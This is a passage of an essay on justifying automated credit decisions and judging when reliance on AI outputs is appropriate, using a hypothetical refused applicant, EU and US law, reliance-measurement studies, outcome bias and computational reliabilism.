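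The problem can also arise without any dishonesty. Ms A might vaguely remember a late phone bill, assume that this is what the lender means by a default, and accept the refusal, even though the defaults belong to someone else. Acceptance is also too strict a test in some cases, because an applicant who would resent any refusal could make a sound decision unjustified by not accepting it.

Tajouri and colleagues partly answer this, because they also describe a justification as offering reasons that a reasonable person could accept, even one who loses by the decision. A reasonable person who knew the company's real aim would reject its story, and one who knew about the namesake would reject the lender's. But this changes the test from whether people accept the reasons to whether they would accept them if they knew the facts. The justification then depends on the facts and the quality of the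 reasons, and actual agreement is only a sign that the reasons may be good. Babic and colleagues make the same point about whole societies when they say that slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had approved of it.

Justification is therefore better defined by whether a decision is acceptable under some standard than by whether anyone accepts it. Trying to persuade the recipient is still useful in practice. Ms A knows that she has never defaulted on anything, and a lender that had to convince her would soon have learned this.

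### What would justify refusing Ms A

If a lender tells a rejected applicant, "Your defaults raised the score from 0.4 to 0.8," it describes how the model reached its output. Adding "We refuse everyone above 0.45" gives the rule the lender applied to that output. To give a reason for the refusal, the lender also has to explain why it set the cutoff at 0.45.

Suppose the lender earns 900 euros on a loan that is repaid and loses 1,100 euros on a default. At a default risk of 0.45, the expected gain (0.55 × 900) and the expected loss (0.45 × 1,100) are both 495 euros, so the lender breaks even. It expects to lose money on riskier applicants. In general, the break-even risk is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here 900 / 2,000.

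This argument works only if the scores are accurate. If just 30 per cent of the applicants who score 0.45 go on to default, the lender's expected gain on each of them is 630 euros and its expected loss is 330, so it is turning away good customers. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish epistemic justification, which concerns whether a model's output is reliable, from moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. They suggest that epistemic justification may be a prerequisite for moral justification, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably treat people unfairly.

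A reliable model can still be unfair, though. It could predict defaults accurately by using postcodes that stand in for ethnicity. Developers may also have chosen the wrong thing to predict. Huang and Grote give the example of health costs, which can be a poor measure of how much care people need. Similarly, the break-even calculation gives the lender a commercial reason for the cut-off, but Ms A has no obvious reason to care about the lender's profits. To justify the cut-off to her, the lender would have to argue that it also protects borrowers from debts they can't repay, or that it applies equally to everyone and uses only relevant facts.

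Huang and Grote reserve the word "justification" for the use of a model as a whole, across everyone it might affect. They treat challenges to individual decisions separately, as a matter of contestability. A person can contest a decision when they have information that gives them a basis for demanding its reversal or review. The information need only show a serious possibility of error. They mention that another philosopher, Dishaw, disagrees and holds that justifying a decision must include giving the reasons for that particular decision.

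Ms A's case supports Dishaw on this point. Justifying the lender's refusal requires at least three premises: that the lender refuses applicants who score above 0.45, that this policy is acceptable, and that accurate information about Ms A gives a score above 0.45. Even if the lender could prove the first two, the refusal would still be unjustified because the third is false. An explanation does not justify a decision by itself, but Ms A can use it to work out which fact to check.

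In a case close to Ms A's, Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. Aisha could find the error from a counterfactual explanation that mentioned the ratio, since she could work out the correct figure. But the bank might give her an equally true counterfactual that didn't mention it. Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to check their data, which is simpler and would have worked for Ms A too.

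*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four functions an explanation can have, and warns that fulfilling one does not automatically fulfil the others. A good letter to Ms A would fulfil all four.

| Function | A sentence in the letter |
|---|---|
| Factual: what influenced the result | "Two recent defaults raised your score from 0.4 to 0.8." |
| Normative: why the standard is just | "We refuse everyone above 0.45, because too many borrowers above that level end up with debts they cannot repay." |
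| Actionable: how to correct the result or have it reviewed | "If these defaults are not yours, send us proof of identity and we will score your application again." |
| Institutional: who approved the decision and who supervises it | "A loan officer made this decision, and our complaints team can review it." |

### What European law gives her

Besides the rules on keeping logs, three EU laws give people a right to some account of an automated decision. The laws differ in their wording and in when they apply.

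| Provision | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and expected consequences of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most types of stand-alone high-risk system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision |
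| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its significance and effects on the decision |

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so Ms A may not be able to rely on it, even though it seems to fit her case. Górski concludes that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. Member states had to apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026.

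The GDPR is harder for Ms A to use, because an officer made the final decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that an outside agency's credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Ms A's lender produced its own score, so she would have to argue that the same reasoning applies. She would not need this argument under the directive, which requires only that automated processing was involved.

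Lawyers have long disagreed about how much explanation the GDPR requires. Its preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but its articles do not use that phrase. Some scholars therefore concluded that people were entitled to learn only how a system works in general. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view and required disclosure of only the overall weights of the factors. An adviser to the Court of Justice had argued in SCHUFA that people should receive both general information and the reasons for the particular result.

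In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates to 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

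The phrase "actually applied" excludes explanations that are merely plausible. But the ruling deals only with describing how a decision was made. A lender could comply by telling Ms A that she would have scored 0.4 if she had not had the two defaults, without explaining why it refuses applicants who score above 0.45.

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 and 2023 that using a complex model did not excuse them from this duty. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty in the Act remains. The reasons lenders must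 give are mainly causes of the decision. "Recent defaults" would normally be enough, and the lender would not have to defend its policy on defaults.

### Górski's case for a broader right

Górski argues that a right to explanation should include a legal justification, because developers created technical explanation methods to find and fix faults in models, while consumers need knowledge they can use to protect their interests. A list of weights, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, does not provide that knowledge. Górski calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction" and wants lenders to set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the decision.

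Górski rejects a narrower reading, under which the right covers only a technical account of the system or its result. In the weakest form of this reading, the lender need only give general information, such as the categories of data and the main factors. Górski objects that this ignores the legal and social setting of a decision. The directive's wording gives this objection some support, because lenders must explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. Under European data protection guidelines, people should also learn why the categories of data are considered relevant, which goes beyond describing how a model works.

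A good objection is that the texts rarely require justification explicitly. Tajouri and colleagues observe that the GDPR has no explicit requirement for one, and that the AI Act does not use the term, though it does use the related language of accountability. In the directive, "effects on the decision" most naturally refers to what the processing changed, so a judge could adopt the narrower reading without ignoring any of the wording.

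Górski also tends to treat useful information and justification as the same thing. A counterfactual such as "without the defaults, you would have been approved" is useful to Ms A but does not justify the decision. A statement about responsible lending might justify the cut-off without being any use to her. Some of Górski's complaints about unintelligible formulas are about bad explanations, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which Górski does not discuss, largely addresses those complaints.

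The need for justification is clearest when someone wants to challenge the rule itself. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. An applicant with two genuine defaults, both from a period of illness, would need to know why the lender counts defaults as it does before she could argue that her case is different. Górski is persuasive about what such a person needs, but less so in claiming that current law already provides it. A lender that adopted the broader approach would still have to include the technical facts in its letters. If Ms A had received only a well-argued defence of the cut-off, she would not have learned about the defaults.

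### Reasons supplied afterwards

A justification usually comes after the decision, so people may suspect that someone made it up to fit. Babic and colleagues argue that its timing is not necessarily a problem. They criticise methods such as SHAP and LIME for presenting rationalisations as the true grounds of an output. This criticism does not apply to a justification, which gives only normative reasons and is not meant to describe how the decision was made. If a hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, people can ask afterwards whether it did so and whether that was the right policy, without knowing what anyone was thinking.

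They compare this to an American appeal court, which examines the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and does not ask whether the judge, as a former prosecutor, secretly favoured the police. They allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence that the judge took a bribe.

The comparison supports part of their view, because it shows that reviewers can often ignore hidden motives. But the trial judge stated those reasons when deciding the case, so the comparison is weaker support for reasons that somebody thinks of later. The exception for bribes also matters more than they suggest. The complaint against the company that rejected applicants by address is mainly about its motive, and a better argument for local hiring would not resolve that complaint.

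American law on government agencies is much stricter about when reasons must be given. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds on which the agency itself acted. The Court applied this rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017, the department had decided to end DACA, a programme that protected from deportation people who had come to the country as children. After a lower court found its explanation inadequate, a new secretary issued a second memorandum in June 2018 with additional reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider reasons that had not been part of the original decision. The department could elaborate on its original reasons, but to rely on new ones it had to make a new decision.

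*Chenery* treats lower courts differently from agencies. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, a higher court should normally uphold it, because the higher court can work out the answer to a question of law for itself. But Congress gave the agency, not the courts, the power to choose among several lawful policies, so a court that supplied a better reason would be making the agency's choice for it.

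A private lender is not bound by *Chenery*, but the same distinction applies. If its policy is simply to refuse everyone above 0.45, a reviewer can enter the correct data, get 0.4 and conclude that Ms A should have had the loan, whatever the officer was thinking. If officers may use their judgement, a reason devised later shows only that a sensible officer could have refused her, not that this officer had any good reason to.

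AI makes it much easier to produce reasons after a decision has been made. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring AI systems to provide legally valid justifications for their decisions, as people often expect from human officials. Górski thinks that language models could write such justifications for lenders, using the case file and the output of technical methods. He warns that the models can invent facts, and proposes adding logical rules that express expert knowledge. Babic and colleagues are sceptical of automating the task at all. They argue that a model may be able to find out what most people consider right, but that this does not establish what is right.

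A more immediate problem for a lender that automates its letters is that a language model could probably write equally convincing defences of refusing Ms A and of approving her, so a reader can learn little about the decision from how well the letter is written. The lender can reduce this problem by recording the policy and the facts it relies on before it sends the refusal, and limiting the model to presenting them. A reviewer can then compare each rule in the letter with the policy in force that day, and each fact with its source.

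## When relying on an output is appropriate

A lender may be able to defend its cut-off even if its officer should not have acted on a particular score. A second applicant, Mr B, helps to separate four questions that are easy to confuse here. The lender's model gives him a default risk of 0.1, and the officer grants him a loan.

The output, a score of 0.1, is correct if the file is Mr B's and about one in ten such applicants defaults. Relying on it is reasonable if the officer has good enough grounds to believe it at the time. The officer could reasonably believe the score and still do something impermissible with it, such as lending at an interest rate above the legal limit. If Mr B's employer closes a month later and he stops paying, the outcome is bad, even though the officer had good grounds and the loan was lawful. His default would not show that the score was wrong, since about one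 in ten such applicants is expected to default.

Whether reliance was appropriate depends on the officer's grounds at the time. Most experiments instead measure whether people followed the AI when its answer was correct.

### Scoring people by results

Researchers usually count reliance as appropriate when a person follows correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, classifies its trials this way. When given no explanations, participants overrode 40 per cent of the incorrect advice.

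This method has a weakness even on its own terms. If the officer would have given the same answer without the AI, their agreement tells us nothing about reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for a first judgement, show them the advice, and then ask for a final decision. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right, and they calculate two rates:

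- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first judgement and incorrect advice in which the person held firm.

Suppose an officer looks at 100 old loan files and predicts whether each borrower repaid.

| First judgement | Advice | Cases | What the officer did |
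|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Kept the right answer every time |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switched in 24, held firm in 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Held firm in 9, switched in 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Kept the wrong answer every time |

Relative AI reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 9 out of 20, or 45 per cent. The six cases in which the officer ignored correct advice count as under-reliance, and the 11 in which the officer gave up a right answer count as over-reliance.

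These rates do not set a threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with advice does better than either the person or the AI alone. The officer meets this standard, with 78 right answers, compared with 65 alone and 75 for the AI. But someone who always follows a nearly perfect AI can only equal it, and so would not meet the standard. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if an AI's errors have no detectable pattern, people should always follow it if it does better on average than they do. Their definition is meant for tasks where people can learn to spot some of the errors.

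The choice of cases also affects the scores. In their own experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right about 86 per cent of reviews in general, but the researchers picked 16 on which it was right half the time, and did not tell participants how accurate it was. Participants who saw advice without explanations switched to correct advice in 30 per cent of the relevant cases and kept their own answer despite incorrect advice in 72 per cent. Their first judgements were right 55.5 per cent of the time. If they had known this figure and the AI's general accuracy of 86 per cent, they would have had good reason to follow the AI whenever they disagreed with it, which would have reduced their relative self-reliance to zero.

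Studies also define reliance differently, so a figure for over-reliance means little unless the reader knows which definition was used. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the older definition, ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third, based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is "appropriate reliance" under the first definition, "correct AI reliance" under the second and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third.

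### Making the best use of the information

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue against judging reliance by its results. In their example, an AI predicts that two applicants with identical loan applications will repay, but one of them defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer should have followed the AI's advice for one applicant and rejected it for the other, although nothing distinguished the two cases. They call reliance judged this way outcome-graded. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would.

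Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measurement in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the AI's advice, and who knows how often the person and the AI are each right in such cases. This decision-maker always picks whichever of the two has the higher expected payoff. Among cases where the two disagree, the appropriate reliance level is the share in which this decision-maker would pick the AI.

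The officer and the AI disagreed about 50 borrowers. Suppose 30 were employees, and the AI was right about 24 of them. The other 20 were self-employed, and the AI was right about only 6, because the officer knows local businesses well. Each right answer is worth one point.

- Always following the AI gives 30 points. Guo and colleagues call the better of the two fixed strategies the rational baseline.
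- Following the AI on employees and the officer on the self-employed gives 24 + 14 = 38 points, which is the rational benchmark.
- The officer in fact got 24 + 9 = 33 points.

The officer followed the AI in 35 of the 50 cases, while the rational decision-maker would have followed it in 30. If the officer had chosen those 35 cases as well as possible, following the AI for all the employees and only five of the self-employed, the expected score would have been 36. So two of the five missing points come from following the AI too often, and three from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 8 points here.

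The officer got 17 of these 50 cases wrong. Even the best use of the available information would have left 12 wrong answers, so most of the errors were bad luck. How to prevent the other five depends on their cause. An officer who relies on the AI too much in general may only need to learn how accurate it is, while one who relies on it in the wrong cases needs help recognizing those cases.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, who had suspected over-reliance when people answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this caused only a small loss. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The size of that loss is less certain. When nearly every case is unique, there is no record of how often the AI is right in cases just like it, so the main analysis treated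 each recorded result as if it had been predictable. This gives the rational decision-maker used for comparison the benefit of hindsight. Guo and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, and report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supported their conclusions.

In an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people relied on the AI more appropriately if they made their own prediction before seeing its prediction. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which asked people for their own judgement first. These 20 may therefore overstate how appropriately people rely on AI at work, where few write down their own answer first.

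### How sure is sure enough?

For a single output, the comparison comes down to a short formula. Let p be the probability that the output is right. Relying on it gains b if it is right and loses c if it is wrong, both measured against the next best option. Relying is better on average if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

Adding p × c to both sides gives p × (b + c) > c, so a person should rely on the output if

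p > c / (b + c)

If b is 1 and c is 4, the bar is 4/5, or 0.8. If the possible gain and loss are equal, it is 0.5. When there are only two possible answers, a bar of 0.5 matches Fok and Weld's advice to go with whoever is more likely to be right.

The next best option can make a large difference to the bar for relying on an output. Suppose that acting on a right output is worth 10 euros, acting on a wrong one costs 40, and the alternative is to do nothing. The bar is then 0.8. If a specialist becomes available whose help is worth 6 euros either way, b falls to 4, c rises to 46, and the bar rises to 0.92. A mediocre tool may therefore be worth relying on when there is nobody to ask, even though a better tool may not be when a specialist is available.

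Applying the rule also requires the probability that this particular output is right, which can be very different from the tool's general accuracy. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) repeats a well-known example about breast cancer screening. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, but only 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy women. The test gives the right result for about nine women in ten, yet a positive result is right only about 7 per cent of the time. Finding this probability is often harder than applying the rule, especially when nobody can explain the output.

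### Whose gains and losses?

The lender's break-even cut-off of 0.45 is an example of this rule, with b at 1,100 euros for a default avoided and c at 900 for a good customer refused. This calculation leaves out the effects on applicants. Suppose good borrowers who are refused have to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of 2,400 euros. If the lender counts that cost, c rises to 3,300 and the cut-off to 0.75, so an applicant with a risk of 0.5 would get the loan. But a refusal may also spare a bad borrower from unpayable debt. If that is worth another 1,100 euros, b doubles to 2,200 and the cut-off drops to 0.6. The formula doesn't specify which of these losses to count, and that choice affects who gets a loan.

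The person using the tool may weigh the harm from errors and the effort of checking differently from their employer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and then decide how carefully to check the result. The worker has to do the checking and redo faulty work, while the institution has a separate payoff. If officers must clear forty files a day and never hear about wrongful refusals, they have a strong incentive to accept outputs too readily. Whether their reliance is appropriate should depend partly on the harm to applicants, even if that harm doesn't affect the officers.

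Some interests do not belong in the sum. If the law forbids refusing people because of their ethnicity, a more accurate prediction does not make such a refusal permissible. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriateness by performance but note that one could also approach it from an ethical perspective. The threshold is best used to test whether the grounds for an otherwise permissible act are strong enough.

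### Bad luck, good luck and Ms A's officer

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI, which happens to be wrong in this case. Judged by the result, this is over-reliance. By the threshold rule, following the AI was right unless a mistake would have done about 100,000 times as much harm as a correct answer would have done good, and discovering the error does not change that. The error may be a reason to check whether the AI has changed, but it does not show that the person misjudged anything.

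A broken tool can also be right by accident. Suppose a faulty update makes the lender's software give everybody a score of 0.4, which happens to be Ms C's true risk. The officer relies on the score and grants the loan, and Ms C repays it. If the officer had already seen fifty identical scores that morning, the officer had no good reason to believe hers, and relying on it was a mistake, though it did no harm. If she was the first applicant after the update and the software had worked well for years, the officer had as much reason to trust the score as on any other day. Whether relying on a broken tool is appropriate therefore depends on whether the user knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

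Suppose 100 in every 100,000 files belong to someone other than the applicant, as Ms A's did. The officer can refuse her immediately or phone her first to confirm the file is hers. A call takes 10 euros' worth of time, and a refusal based on a stranger's debts does 2,000 euros' worth of harm. Compared with calling, refusing immediately saves 10 euros if the file is hers and loses 1,990 if it is not, so it is better on average only if the probability that the file is hers exceeds 1,990 / 2,000, or 0.995.

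If the screen shows only a name, the probability that the file is hers is 0.999. This is just above the threshold, so the officer may rely on the score.

Now suppose the screen shows a date of birth that does not match the application. The file may still be Ms A's, because people mistype dates. If 200 of the 99,900 correct files and all 100 wrong files show a mismatch, one mismatch in three comes from a wrong file. The probability that the file is Ms A's falls to 0.67, which is far below 0.995 and below even the 0.8 of the simpler example. The officer should have called, even though the file was still more likely than not to be Ms A's. The mismatch is a defeater even if the call would have revealed a typing error.

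### Knowing how it ended

People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had heart trouble that stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind this decision on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died.

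The physician knew the same facts in both versions, and they supported the operation. If we count only years of life, success gains five years and death loses ten, so operating is the better choice when the probability of survival is above 10/15, or about 0.67, and here it was 0.92.

The students saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answer from memory, which would have reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The difference was roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, up from 0.2 to 0.5 in the original. It appeared even among people who said outcomes should not count.

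This outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, which changes how likely an event seems. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome judged it to have been more likely, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. In the threshold rule, hindsight bias distorts the reviewer's estimate of p. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities to rule this out, but people still judged the decision by its result.

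Both biases would work against Ms A's officer. A reviewer who knows about the namesake will probably think the file looked suspicious, and will judge the decision harshly even if the file did not. One precaution is to mix the file with ordinary ones and give them all to another officer who does not know how any of the cases ended.

Outcomes are still useful evidence in some situations. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision if we don't know what the decision-maker knew. Outcomes also help people estimate probabilities for similar decisions later. Discovering one namesake should make the lender less confident in its file matching from then on, but the officer had to decide without that information.

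### One decision or a policy for many

A single act of reliance can be appropriate, as can a policy, even though p describes how often outputs are right in cases of a certain kind. The measures from Guo and colleagues and from Schemmer and colleagues are also rates over many cases. But a person who has to decide about Ms A can apply what is known from those cases to hers, and the resulting decision can be right or wrong in her case alone.

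The hard part for a user is deciding which other cases hers resembles. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information that people can use. If people know only the AI's past performance, their best policy is to follow it always or never. If they also know details of the case, they can make exceptions. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it tends to get snow wrong. Whether the AI's result is positive or negative can matter too. If an AI rarely gives a false positive, a user can accept its positive results and examine only the negative ones.

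An officer who has seen the mismatched date can't defend the refusal by saying that the software is right about 99.9 per cent of all files, because the officer knew this file belonged to a group for which the software is much less reliable.

An officer can also make a reasonable decision under a bad policy. When the screen shows only a name, a wrong file turns up once in 1,000 refusals and causes 2,000 euros of harm. The expected harm is therefore 2 euros per refusal, too little to justify a 10-euro phone call to every refused applicant. But software could compare dates of birth for a few cents, and a lender that doesn't set this up is inappropriately relying on its file matching, even if none of its officers has done anything wrong.

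### What the user should have checked

The information available to someone must include what they could have found out with reasonable effort, as well as what they already knew. Otherwise, people could make their reliance appropriate by never looking. As the phone call shows, checking is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the effort it takes.

A check is also useful only if it can change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an AI agent that can act on a stored memory, verify it first, or refuse to act. If little is at stake, the agent would act whatever the result of the check. If a great deal is at stake and the check is imperfect, it would refuse even if the memory passed. Checking can be worthwhile only between these extremes, and only if the expected benefit outweighs the time and resources it takes.

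More checking is not always better. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) compared language models' choices with the best available policy. In one set of 74 scenarios, a model could test a collaborator before starting work. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios, and skipping the test was best in the other 32. In one of those 32, six of the seven models tested anyway, which raised the expected cost slightly, from 10.009 to 10.262. Gemini made the best remaining choices after its test succeeded, so its later decisions alone would not have revealed the mistake.

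Lawyers have a professional duty to check AI output. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the American Bar Association told them in 2024 that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing of the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In March 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges can apply. The rule requires anyone who files a document written with AI to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases or statutes.

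Williams argues that this kind of review catches only some errors. A lawyer can look up every case a draft cites, but nothing in the draft points to an important case it leaves out. To find that case, the lawyer has to redo the research, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A user who has checked every line may therefore have good reason to believe what an output says, but not that it is complete.

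He also objects that the rules require a judgement that users cannot make properly, because nobody has gathered good evidence of how often these tools fail at particular legal tasks, how badly, and how easily people notice. This is a fair criticism of the institutions, but it does not excuse a lawyer who fails to check the citations, since looking them up takes little effort and an invented case can do great damage. Under the rule, a quick check is better than a guess when p is unknown and the possible loss is large.

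### Why researchers still count outcomes

A practical objection is that a standard based on a person's grounds for relying on an answer may be impossible to apply. Researchers can observe whether the answer was right and whether the person followed it, but not what the person knew, expected or could have found out.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, want to give outcomes even more weight in judging whether people rely on language models appropriately. The usual measures need a single piece of advice that is right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects. But in a long conversation, a user may adopt a model's argument and reject its conclusion. Career advice may also have no correct answer, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) says the same of personal and moral advice generally. Ibrahim and colleagues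 therefore suggest that relying on a model could count as appropriate if the user achieves the desired outcome, and as over-reliance if the user does not.

When applied to one person, this definition does not separate judgement from luck. Someone who follows sensible advice to retrain as a nurse and then develops an unforeseeable back injury has not relied on the advice too much. Across thousands of people the luck largely averages out, so their results are good evidence of whether such advice deserves to be followed. Outcomes can therefore be used to estimate p, b and c, but whether reliance was appropriate still depends on what the person should have done given those estimates.

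Guo and colleagues use recorded outcomes in this way to infer what the rational decision-maker would have chosen. This is easiest in a laboratory, where the researchers decide what each participant sees. At work, it is harder but still possible, because someone has to find out what was on the screen and collect enough similar cases.

Researchers can also observe whether people check an AI's output. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that relying heavily on a system while verifying little may be a sign of over-reliance, even when the usual measures look good. An officer who never looks at the dates of birth will decide files almost as accurately as a careful colleague until someone like Ms A applies.

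## Justified reliance on an output that nobody can explain

To apply the threshold rule, a person needs to know how likely an output is to be right. They can judge this by following the system's reasoning or by looking at outside evidence, such as how often the system has been right before. Most people come to trust a thermometer in the second way. The philosopher Juan Durán has developed this second approach into a theory called computational reliabilism.

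Durán and Nico Formanek first proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended it to machine learning. In outline, the argument is:

1. People are justified in believing something if a reliable process produced the belief.
2. An algorithm is a reliable process if its outputs are true most of the time.
3. Indicators outside the algorithm, such as validation and a good track record, can show that it is reliable.
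4. People can therefore be justified in believing its outputs without any insight into how it works.

The first premise comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a novice and an expert bird-watcher who both correctly believe they are looking at a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified because it comes from a reliable ability to recognise birds, even though the expert could not describe the mental steps involved.

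In the second premise, "most of the time" refers to a tendency as well as a past record. In an example from *Grounds for trust*, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, unlike a good cup that a bad machine made by luck.

The third premise takes the most work to establish. Durán groups the indicators into technical performance, fit with scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by other people. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff could trust its doses if developers had compared its results with known solutions and experimental data, it had a history of success, and specialists had judged it sound.

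Durán does not think accuracy alone justifies relying on an output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort about 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers retrained it on random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. But whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and courts, and the network had no connection to any established theory of crime. Durán therefore denies that its output could justify calling anybody a criminal.

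Scrutiny by others matters even when the science is good. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible treatments, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The team that proposed the drug largely accepted the warning, and research on it continued.

If a faulty update has made the lender's software unreliable, then under the first premise the officer's belief in the next score is unjustified, even if nobody could have known about the fault. But the officer may still have been right to act on the score, because appropriate reliance depends on the information available. The third premise is therefore the most useful for judging reliance, because it concerns evidence that people can have.

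### Medicines that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood was still unclear after half a century of use. The evidence that these drugs helped was much better than any explanation of why. Doctors have also made mistakes by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this theory was false.

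Some defenders of opaque medical AI conclude that testing matters more than explanation, because choosing an interpretable system over a more accurate opaque one means more wrong diagnoses. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that prioritizing it is a "lethal prejudice".

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* reports a similar comparison that Babic made in a 2022 discussion with the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez. He said that patients take prescribed drugs without understanding the biology because they trust the regulatory process behind them. Both speakers thought that people overvalue mechanistic explanations. But Doshi-Velez added that people can almost always check which process an interpretable model followed, and that they lose this check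 with an opaque one. A partial view of a large model is less dependable, just as small snapshots of a mountain might each look flat.

The comparison with medicines supports computational reliabilism, but it also shows how much evidence the theory requires. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and the tablets sold next year contain the same substance as those in the trial. But a software supplier can change a model without changing its name, and a customer can use it on people unlike those in the tests. Drug trials also usually measure patient outcomes, while tests of a model often measure only whether its predictions were right.

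### The case for models people can read

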